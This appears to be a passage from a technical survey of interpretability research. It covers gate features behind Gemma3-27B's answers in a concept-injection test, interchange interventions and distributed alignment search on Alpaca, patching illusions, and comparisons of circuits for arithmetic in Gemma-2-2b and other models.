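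The feed-forward part of layer 45 had the largest effect on these reports. Replacing its output with the average from uninjected runs lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. No attention layer had much effect when removed alone.

To find the features responsible, Macar and colleagues scored each transcoder feature by its direct effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No":

$$\text{score} = a\; w \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}).$$

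Here $a$ is the feature's activity, $w$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the directions that raise the logits of the two answers. The 200 features with the most negative scores, which promote "No" most strongly, are the candidates for what the paper calls *gate* features. In ordinary text, many of them respond just before or within negative answers. They are default features in the sense used here, and differ from the gate heads of Zou and colleagues, which are attention heads.

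### The inverted V

The highest-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45, or L45 F9959. On ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". In the injection test, its activity is highest at zero strength and falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the vector, so a plot of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

A single feature that reads the vector directly can't produce this curve, because a ReLU of a weighted sum either never falls or never rises as the strength increases. It takes at least one earlier step. Suppose one feature responds to a positive injection and another to a negative one, and both suppress the gate:

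$$g(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\alpha)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - w|\alpha|\big).$$

With $b = 1$ and $w = \tfrac18$, the gate equals 1 with no injection and 0.5 at strengths of 4 and −4. This is the simplest circuit that gives an inverted V, and the real circuit has far more inputs.

Macar and colleagues call these earlier features *evidence carriers*. They looked for features whose activity rises with the strength of the injection and whose output direction points against the input direction of a gate. Hundreds of thousands of features qualified, with the largest concentration in layer 38, just after the injection. Some are tied to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to the vector for "granite". Others are more general, such as those for interjections and informal transitions. Different injected concepts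 activate different carriers, but the carriers suppress many of the same gates.

### Turning the default back on

In most studies, ablating a feature reduces its activity. Here, Macar and colleagues ablated a gate by resetting it to its value in an uninjected run, where it is *more* active. This turns the default "No" back on while the injected vector is still in the model. They did the reverse by copying the gates' lower values from an injected run into a clean one. The same two operations on evidence carriers gave a useful comparison:

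| Run | Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | Reset the top gates to their uninjected values | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Clean | Give the gates their injected values | Up to 25.1% |
| Injected | Reset about 441,000 carriers to their uninjected values | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Clean | Give the carriers their injected values | Up to about 10.5% |

Restoring the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections. Weakening the gates can produce a false "Yes" with no injected vector, as it did in 25.1% of the clean runs. But a real injection produced a much higher rate, 39.5%, so something other than these gates must also contribute.

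No more than 200 gates account for most of the change. The carriers' influence is spread across many carriers, and removing only the highest-ranked ones changed the detection rate little.

The team also tested whether the evidence carriers suppress the gate. At an injection strength of 4, the gate L45 F9959 had an activity of about 1,700 to 2,300 across six concepts. Resetting all of its evidence carriers roughly doubled this, to between 3,800 and 5,950, while resetting features with little connection to the gate hardly changed it. The carriers therefore suppress the gate, although in these runs the injection had weakened it without turning it off.

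### How training built the default

The inverted V is much weaker in the base version of Gemma3-27B. The base model also can't do the task. It reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not the researchers had injected one. Later training evidently built at least part of the gating, and probably most of it.

Macar and colleagues analysed both versions with transcoders trained on the chat model. These transcoders may describe the base model less accurately, which could make its curve look flatter. In experiments on whole layers, which avoid this problem, they found no layer in the base model with an effect like that of layer 45.

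The team could also see when the ability appeared in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, because it has public checkpoints from each stage of training. The model still gave many false reports after training on example answers, but almost none after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Repeating this stage on a small scale gave a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-report rate, whereas training only on the better answers left the detection rate 13.5 points below it. The contrast between the answers seems to matter more than their subject, since pairs about mathematics or code alone also helped.

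This resembles the findings about names. Ferrando and colleagues found their detectors in a base model, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's default refusal depends on the chat format. In both cases, later training seems to have added a cautious default to a model that already carried relevant information.

The default isn't the same as the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls such refusals, and the inverted V remained. But at a strength of 2, the detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

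### Does injection simply favour "Yes"?

Large added vectors might push a model towards answering "Yes" to any question, even if the model detects nothing. Victor Godet found signs of this in another model, Mistral-22B. Injection shifted its answers towards "Yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was about injected thoughts. The lack of false reports in Gemma's clean runs doesn't rule out this bias, which would appear only after an injection.

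Macar and colleagues tested whether the model detects some concept vectors because they happen to point along a single direction that promotes "Yes". For this direction, they used the average difference between concepts that the model often detected and concepts that it rarely detected. If the direction fully explained detection, swapping the vectors' components along it between the two groups should have reversed the results. Instead, the swap lowered the detection rate for the often-detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping everything except those components lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts contributed to detection.

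Results from opposite vectors also count against this account. If a vector promotes "Yes" by pointing along one direction, its reverse should promote "No". The team took pairs of often-detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led to detections. This is expected if the gate's response is an inverted V, because the gate then weakens in either direction.

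The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" didn't seem to matter. Restoring them to their uninjected values hardly changed the detection rate, and copying their injected values into clean runs produced almost no reports. The injection works mainly by weakening "No".

These results are strong evidence against a single "Yes" direction, but they don't fully answer the objection. The main gates respond to negative answers in all kinds of text, so weakening them could also make "Yes" more likely on unrelated questions. A test without yes-or-no answers avoids this problem. Godet later found that a model could beat chance on such a test, and the models that Zou and colleagues studied could often name the altered position. For Gemma3-27B, the gates explain how an injection changes the answer, but they may not be specific to questions about injected thoughts.

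### Is the gate itself a switch?

The model answers either "Yes" or "No", but the gate's activity falls gradually as the injection gets stronger, and it can still be well above zero at a strength of 4. This graded activity can become a definite answer at the output, where "Yes" and "No" compete.

Suppose that a fully active set of gates adds 6 to the logit of "No", and that everything else favours "Yes" by 3. If $g$ is the fraction of the gates' normal activity that remains, and only these two answers are possible, the probability of "Yes" is

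$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-6g)}}.$$

| Remaining gate activity $g$ | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.75 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% |

In this invented example, the answer goes from nearly always "No" to nearly always "Yes" as the gate weakens in equal steps. If the model always chose the likelier answer, it would switch at $g = 0.5$. Anything else that favours "Yes" moves this point. Removing the refusal direction may do this, which would explain why detection rose so much while the gate kept its inverted-V shape.

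The measured behaviour fits this account. Macar and colleagues made vectors that ranged from typical of rarely detected concepts to typical of often-detected ones and beyond. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve along this range. They describe this as a threshold, but the table gives the same shape with no threshold in the gate. Most individual concepts also had intermediate detection rates, although each answer was two-valued. Of the 500 concepts, the model never detected 63 and detected 55 at least 90% of the time, with the other 382 in between.

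The gate therefore fails the first criterion, which requires a detector with two levels. The gate is also the default response, not the detector. The carriers together detect the injection, and each responds gradually too. Their sum could still form a step if later neurons flattened it at both ends, but the gate's published curves don't show two flat levels.

The second criterion is much better supported, because changing the gates changes the answer in both directions. But other components must also be able to keep the answer at "No". Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to the model on every trial, raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts. The vector suppressed the gate L45 F9959, yet the model still made no false reports on trials without an injected concept.

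The third criterion requires the gates to select between two larger computations, and there is little evidence that they do. The model can name the injected concept even when the default is on. When the researchers began its answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and still did so 46.2% of the time after they restored the gates. The gates mostly control whether the model begins with "Yes", and once it has, that opening leads it to name something.

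Haiku's refusals look similar. Features that promote the name of a sport are active even while the model apologises, so the default outweighs them without turning them off. In the Batson example, the effect of strengthening the "known answer" features grew gradually. The detector there measures familiarity, which is a more natural property than the one in the injection test, because people do ask about names that a model only half recognises. Measuring the "can't answer" features on many such names would show whether the default has two levels or weakens gradually as names become more familiar.

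## Testing for an internal yes-or-no variable by swapping activations

In most of the studies above, researchers started with a component, such as a neuron or a feature, and investigated what it does. Researchers can also start with a proposed if-then rule and search the network for the yes-or-no value that the rule depends on. For example, if a task requires a model to compute whether a price is above a lower bound, the model's activations may contain a direction that represents the answer.

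A linear probe could find such a direction by computing the comparison itself, since the activations must carry the price and the bound in some form. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) studied a small recurrent network that had to count tokens. Two of its 20 neurons closely followed the count. When the researchers copied both neurons' values from one sequence into another, the output matched the new count in only 40% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

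### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An *interchange intervention* uses activation patching to test a prediction. Researchers propose an algorithm that solves the task and includes the variable of interest. They run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and copy the part of the activation thought to hold the variable from the source run into the base run. They then make the same swap in the algorithm, whose variables are explicit, and check whether its output matches the network's.

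In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a version of the LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two bounds, and otherwise no. One algorithm for this task computes two yes-or-no variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers "Yes" if both are true. A swap of the first variable works like this:

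| Run | Bounds | Amount | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 and 8.00 | 5.00 | true | true | Yes |
| Source | 4.00 and 9.00 | 2.00 | false | true | No |
| Base after the swap | 3.00 and 8.00 | 5.00 | false | true | No |

If the copied part of Alpaca's activations encodes the variable, Alpaca should now answer "No", even though the amount in the text is still 5.00.

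This pair alone proves little, because the source's answer is also "No", so copying a direction that holds the final answer would have the same effect. A source with bounds of 1.00 and 4.00 and an amount of 6.00 distinguishes the two possibilities. Its answer is "No" only because the amount is above the upper bound. Copying "above the lower bound" from this source should leave the base at "Yes", whereas copying the final answer would still change it to "No".

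The standard score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\}.$$

Here $N(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's output on base $b_i$ after the swap from source $s_i$, and $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Any IIA score needs a baseline, because the algorithm predicts no change on many pairs, and an intervention that does nothing will usually match it there. Without that comparison, an IIA of 0.6 can be no evidence that the network computes the variable.

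### Learning where the variable is

Nobody knows in advance which part of an activation holds the variable, and it may be spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the location by gradient descent. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates the result back. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the rotation so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

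Ordinary DAS requires researchers to choose the number of coordinates, so they have to repeat the search for each size they want to try. Wu and colleagues introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size too. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, $R$ is the rotation and $m$ is a mask with one entry per coordinate, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot R h_b + m\odot R h_s\big),$$

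where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask is close to 1 between two learned boundaries and close to 0 outside them:

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-k}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $k$ indexes the coordinates, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the boundaries, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The mask's edges start soft, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the edges, and for the final test the team set every mask entry to 0 or 1. An algorithm with two variables gets two masks that don't overlap.

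Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation has 16.8 million parameters. In successful searches, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

### Which algorithm fits Alpaca

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. Two check the boundaries, one with a variable for only the lower bound and the other with a variable for each bound. The midpoint algorithm computes the middle of the price range and answers "Yes" if the amount is within half the range's width of that midpoint. The bracket-identity algorithm passes on both bounds as a single variable.

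Of these algorithms, only the boundary checks predict that the swap in the table above would change the answer to "No". Copying the source's midpoint of 6.50 into the base would leave the answer at "Yes", because 5.00 is 1.50 away from that midpoint, which is less than 2.50, half the width of the base's range. Copying the source's bounds would also leave it at "Yes", because 5.00 lies between 4.00 and 9.00.

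The team searched seven layers at each token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The best scores were:

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundary checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85, so the boundary checks matched about as well as the model's errors allow. They exceeded their baseline by about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for the other two. The result also depended on finding the right subspace. At layer 10, on a token shortly after the amount, replacing the learned rotation with a random one reduced the score for both boundary checks from 0.83 to 0.53.

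The comparison is somewhat unfair to the losing algorithms. A midpoint or a pair of bounds depends only on the instruction, which comes before the amount, so Alpaca could store either one at those earlier tokens and let attention heads read it from there. The team did not search those tokens. The low scores show that swaps at the searched positions don't transfer the midpoint or the bounds well, but they don't rule out such a variable elsewhere in the model.

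The boundary-check variables seem to represent more than the words "yes" and "no". Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on the original instruction and tested it on prompts that asked for "True" or "False". The highest IIA was 0.83, with a task accuracy of 0.84. The match broke down only in the last few layers at the final token, where the model probably turns its decision into a particular word.

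### Effects that the intervention creates

A successful swap shows that the patched activation can change the output, but that activation may never occur on real inputs, and it may affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on every input.

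Take a base of 1 and a source of 5:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with unit 3 copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with direction (1, 1, 0) copied | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same output as copying the third unit, but leaves the third unit unchanged. Because the first unit differs between the inputs, the patch sets the dormant second unit to 2, a value it never otherwise takes.

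Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and ended with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model uses a yes-or-no signal for which name came first. The team measured how much patching this signal reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared. Patching all the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer gave −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly. Patching only a single direction that DAS had learned in the same layer gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

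Makelov et al. (2023) used this drop as a sign of a dormant pathway. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects good directions. They removed the ignored part of the direction for unit 3 in the three-unit network, and patching along the remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

The result is 1.8 only if the remaining vector is left at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally requires a unit vector, and rescaling the remaining vector to unit length gives 5 again. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has only one output, so removing the components that don't affect the output leaves the same direction in both cases. The test can be informative in a layer with many outputs, but neither passing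 nor failing it is decisive.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result reflects a failed search rather than an illusion, since the learned direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably shifts the preference halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues would regard a dormant pathway that works when activated as a real fact about the network. That view is reasonable for controlling a model, but a switch has to operate on real inputs, where a dormant pathway does nothing.

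Copying the whole activation is a more useful control because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each direction. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, while copying along a unit vector $d$ changes it by

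$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(\Delta\cdot d).$$

The effects of copying along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying everything, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others move the output the opposite way. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying everything gives 1. Copying along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ gives 1.207, and copying along the direction perpendicular to it gives −0.207. The dormant pathway appears again when $w = (0, 1)$, where copying everything gives 0 but copying along the halfway direction gives 0.5.

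A method that rewards larger effects tends to find such halfway directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the difference in scores disappeared.

Boundless DAS trains towards the algorithm's answer with cross-entropy, the loss that produced the excess, so its scores could be inflated too. IIA records only which answer the model ranks highest, so it would often hide this. Two of the price results are consistent with inflation. The lower-bound check scored 0.90, above the model's own accuracy, and the score for both checks reached 0.71 on 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can put the model in a better state, and that the model uses the same mechanism when it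 narrowly misses the right answer. But a trained intervention might also supply part of the answer itself.

For the price task, a good control would use sources that differ from the base only in the amount, such as 2.00 instead of 5.00. Copying the whole activation at the chosen position should then change "Yes" to "No". If copying the learned subspace changes the answer but copying the whole activation doesn't, the subspace probably works through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

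Checking whether the patched activation looks unusual is less informative. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the natural range, though this doesn't by itself make the conclusions drawn from them wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance from natural activations at the patched site is a poor guide, because it can be just as large when the change lies in directions that later layers ignore as when it activates a hidden pathway.

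### Algorithms that fit too easily

A high IIA also means little if the search could have fitted almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for the task fits any network perfectly when an arbitrary invertible function replaces the rotation. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that the set of inputs is countable, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers. It also assumes that every input produces a different activation in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, the function can identify the input from the activation, look up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose an activation that produces that output.

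Sutter and colleagues also found such functions in practice. In the task with two names, they trained flexible nonlinear functions on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and IIA on new examples was close to 100%. Linear functions came close to this only in a fully trained model.

Boundless DAS allows only rotations, which rules out this kind of lookup table but requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly. A rotation may miss a variable stored in a nonlinear form, so a low IIA doesn't show that the variable is absent.

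Even linear functions can be too flexible to distinguish between two algorithms. Grant and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a token as many times as they had just seen it. One algorithm for this keeps a single count that goes up and then down, while another keeps two counts and compares them. For one type of network, linear functions that could stretch as well as rotate gave an IIA above 95% for both algorithms. The single count is the difference between the other two, which may be why a linear function could fit either algorithm. With rotations alone, the scores for these networks were much lower.

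Training the same search on a network with random weights shows how much the search can fit by chance. On a random version of LLaMA-7B, Wu and colleagues got scores between 0% and 69%, while always guessing the most common answer would score 66%. They also found a subspace that made the random network favour the words "dog" and "give". When they changed the prompts or used a second random network, the scores fell to zero.

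Alpaca's subspaces generalized much better across such changes. A rotation trained only on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 also worked on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, with a highest IIA of 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction also had little effect. Such transfer is stronger evidence than a good score on new examples of the same kind, because Sutter and colleagues obtained good scores of that sort even from random networks.

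These controls can show that an algorithm fits better than chance, but not that it is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team tested two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Across many small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping.

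The number of mappings grew with the size of the network and fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of mappings, but they are also much larger, and nobody can search them exhaustively. Preferring the simplest algorithm helps a little, but in these experiments it was not enough to single out one explanation. A better approach is to look for swaps where the remaining algorithms would produce different outputs.

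### Two values in the algorithm, many in the network

Some pairs of algorithms can't be distinguished by any swap. Suppose Alpaca stores the amount minus the lower bound, instead of whether the amount is above the lower bound. In the worked example, this difference is 2.00 in the base and −2.00 in the source. Copying −2.00 into the base makes the answer "No", just as copying "false" does. The answer depends only on whether the difference is positive, so the two algorithms give the same answer after every possible swap and always have the same IIA.

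The price result therefore doesn't show that Alpaca's internal variable has only two levels. The transfer to a new price range doesn't show this either, since a difference would transfer just as well. Interchange interventions provide evidence for the criterion that changing the detector changes the output, but the first criterion, that the detector has two levels, needs a separate test.

A variable that fits an exact algorithm can still be graded rather than discrete. In another version of their counting task, Grant and colleagues found a subspace in recurrent networks that fitted a whole-number count well, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell fairly smoothly as the swapped counts became larger or further apart. If the networks had stored the count as a set of separate symbols, the errors should not have depended on the size of the numbers. The training data for both the networks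 and the subspace search contained more small numbers, which may account for part of the pattern.

Researchers could test Alpaca by swapping in intermediate values, keeping one base and using sources with a lower bound of 4.00 and amounts such as 2.00, 3.50, 3.90, 4.10 and 6.00. After each swap, they would record the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", not just the answer. If the variable has two values, amounts of 2.00 and 3.90 should lower this difference equally, and amounts above 4.00 should leave it unchanged. If the variable is graded, 3.90 should lower it less than 2.00 does. Researchers would need to examine each run separately, because averaging the runs could make an abrupt change look gradual.

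It is also possible to create intermediate values artificially. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the residual stream at the last token, after the first layer, with

$$A + \alpha(B - A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the activations from two prompts and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 in small steps. For prompts with quite different continuations, such as one that ended in "was very" and one that ended in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly and then stayed nearly constant again. For similar prompts it changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. The curves became sharper with training and with model size, and models with random weights gave nearly straight lines.

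The same method would work on a learned subspace if researchers blended only the coordinates that the mask selects. An abrupt change would show that later layers respond sharply to the subspace, but the subspace could still hold a graded value. Janiak and colleagues also found abrupt changes between unrelated prompts, so a jump isn't specific to a yes-or-no variable. Blended activations may also never occur naturally, which raises the problem of dormant pathways again. Swapping in activations from real inputs near the bound avoids this problem. Measuring the subspace's values on those inputs would provide more direct evidence, since a two-valued detector's values should form two clusters even when the amounts are only a few cents from the bound.

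## Comparing the circuits used on either side of a boundary

A swap can show that a yes-or-no variable changes a model's answer, but not whether different components produce the answer on each side of the threshold. Researchers can test this without a candidate detector by comparing the model's *circuits*, the sets of components and connections it relies on, for inputs below and above the threshold.

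Researchers divide the inputs into groups by the property of interest, such as the number of digits in a sum. For each group, they use activation patching to score each component's importance, then compare the scores of neighbouring groups. If the computation changes gradually, the similarity should be about the same for every pair of neighbours. A switch should produce high similarity between groups on the same side of the threshold and a sharp drop between the two neighbouring groups on either side of it.

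### Algorithmic stability

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, call a model *algorithmically stable* over a set of tasks $T$ if no two of its circuits for those tasks are too far apart:

$$\sup_{t,t'\in T}\rho\big(\mathrm{alg}(m,t),\,\mathrm{alg}(m,t')\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathrm{alg}(m,t)$ is the smallest circuit in model $m$ that explains task $t$, $\rho$ is a distance between circuits, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit that the researchers choose. The left-hand side is the largest distance between any two circuits. If the distance between two tasks' circuits exceeds $\varepsilon$, the model undergoes an *algorithmic phase transition* between those tasks. This transition occurs between inputs to a trained model, unlike the phase transitions that happen during training.

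Under this definition, a phase transition doesn't have to be sudden. Suppose that eight tasks form a sequence in which each circuit is 0.1 away from the next, and that these distances add up. The first and last circuits are then 0.7 apart, which counts as a phase transition when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, even though all the steps are the same size. To find a switch, researchers have to look at the distances between neighbouring circuits.

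### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

Sun and colleagues sorted additions such as 43 + 90 into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Each prompt began with two solved examples from the same class. For each class, they took 1,000 pairs of problems with different answers. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first problem's run into the second's, and measured how much this restored the probability of the first answer.

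The model's accuracy suggested where to look for changes. It fell as the operands got longer, and was higher when the longer operand came first. It fell more slowly when one operand had a single digit. The team therefore predicted different circuits for three groups of problems, and reported these patterns:

| Group | Number of classes | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 8 | Mostly in layers 14 to 17 |
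| One single-digit operand | 14 | In early and late layers, depending on which operand is longer |
| All others | 42 | Spread throughout the model |

Sums of two single-digit numbers fit both of the first two groups, and the table counts them under equal lengths. The circuit for these sums differed from all the others. The team suggests that the model has memorised the sums and that the other circuits reuse this one, but did not test either idea.

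The evidence for sharp changes is mainly visual. The team used t-SNE, which maps similar items close together, and classes from the same group tended to appear near each other. But t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than larger distances. It can break a continuous range into clumps, especially when set to use only about three neighbours per point, as it was here. The team also correlated the head scores of every pair of classes, but didn't test whether the correlation drops more at the edges of the groups than elsewhere.

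The study found no detector that selects a circuit, but its design made finding one unlikely. The two problems in each pair came from the same class, so a head that detects the number of digits would have nearly the same output in both runs. Copying that output from one run to the other would change almost nothing, and the head would get a low score no matter how important it was.

The team also patched only attention heads, on the grounds that feed-forward layers mainly retrieve facts. For arithmetic, this is a serious omission.

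### The same comparison with more components

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025), one of the three researchers, repeated the comparison with feed-forward layers included. He scored more than 79,000 connections between components of Gemma-2-2b. He compared the classes by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classes rank the connections by importance, and linked any two classes whose correlation reached a cutoff $\alpha$.

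At $\alpha = 0.6$, the classes formed roughly five clusters: equal lengths, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a single-digit second operand. At $\alpha = 0.4$ they formed only one.

How the clusters split as the cutoff $\alpha$ rises is more informative than their number at any one cutoff. If a few large gaps separated the circuits, the number of clusters would stay constant over a wide range of cutoffs. If the circuits changed in many steps of similar size, they would stay in one cluster up to some cutoff and then split into many over a narrow range. Sun found that 80% of the clusters appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, which looks more like many similar steps. Problems with a longer first operand separated from those with a longer second operand earlier, at about 0.53, which is some evidence of a larger gap. A gradual change from equal to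 very unequal lengths would also produce the cluster for lengths that differ by one digit.

Accuracy declined smoothly within clusters but fell abruptly between some of them, for example from 6-digit plus 6-digit problems to 6-digit plus 7-digit ones. This makes the clusters more credible, but it doesn't show that a change of circuit caused the errors, because harder problems could both lower accuracy and alter the importance scores.

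A second experiment in the same paper shows that circuits and accuracy can be only loosely related. Phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses did not change the correct answer, but the circuits differed and accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again, but accuracy was much more stable. Sun accepts that two different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and argues that a model without such duplicates should generalise better.

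### Many neurons with overlapping ranges

A model can use different components for different numbers without having separate algorithms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied simple sums in four language models, including Llama3-8B. Feed-forward layers affected the answers more than attention heads did. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the position where the answer begins. The middle and late feed-forward layers then produced the answer.

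Many neurons in these layers respond to simple numerical patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between about 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is in a certain range or is even. Each neuron raises the correct answer's logit only a little, but together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

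Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero to test whether they matter in the cases their patterns predict. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and fell less on other problems. Some accuracy would be expected to remain if several types of neuron support every answer.

An invented example shows how this could look like a change of algorithm. Suppose that each neuron covers a range of 30 results and that a new range starts every 5, so six neurons are active for any result. Results of 100 and 105 share five of them, 100 and 115 share three, and 100 and 130 share none, even though all the neurons work the same way and no mechanism switches between circuits.

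Grouping numbers by length makes this problem worse. Three-digit numbers average about 550 and four-digit numbers about 5,500, so most numbers in one group are far from those in the other. Neurons with overlapping ranges could produce a large difference between the groups even if the network doesn't switch computations at 1,000. Comparing 990–999 with 1,000–1,009 would be a better test.

These neurons may not explain the results in Gemma-2-2b. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied treat a number such as 226 as one token, whereas Gemma splits it into separate digits. They note that a model that splits numbers this way might use a different method, such as adding digit by digit.

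### Different circuits that do the same thing

A component's importance can also change even when the computation stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model saw five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and had to produce the target. The team kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in the training data.

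Three searches for a circuit in each band, each with new words, used a method that removes connections as long as the output changes little. Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was similarly small in every model, though statistically reliable.

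The important test was whether the differences affected performance. The team started with the connections that the circuits for all conditions shared, and added those found for only one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band itself}} .$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency would be close to zero if the connections served only one band, but the lowest figure for any model was 81%. In the four larger models, activations copied from one band into another also carried the right target word at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised but do the same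 job.

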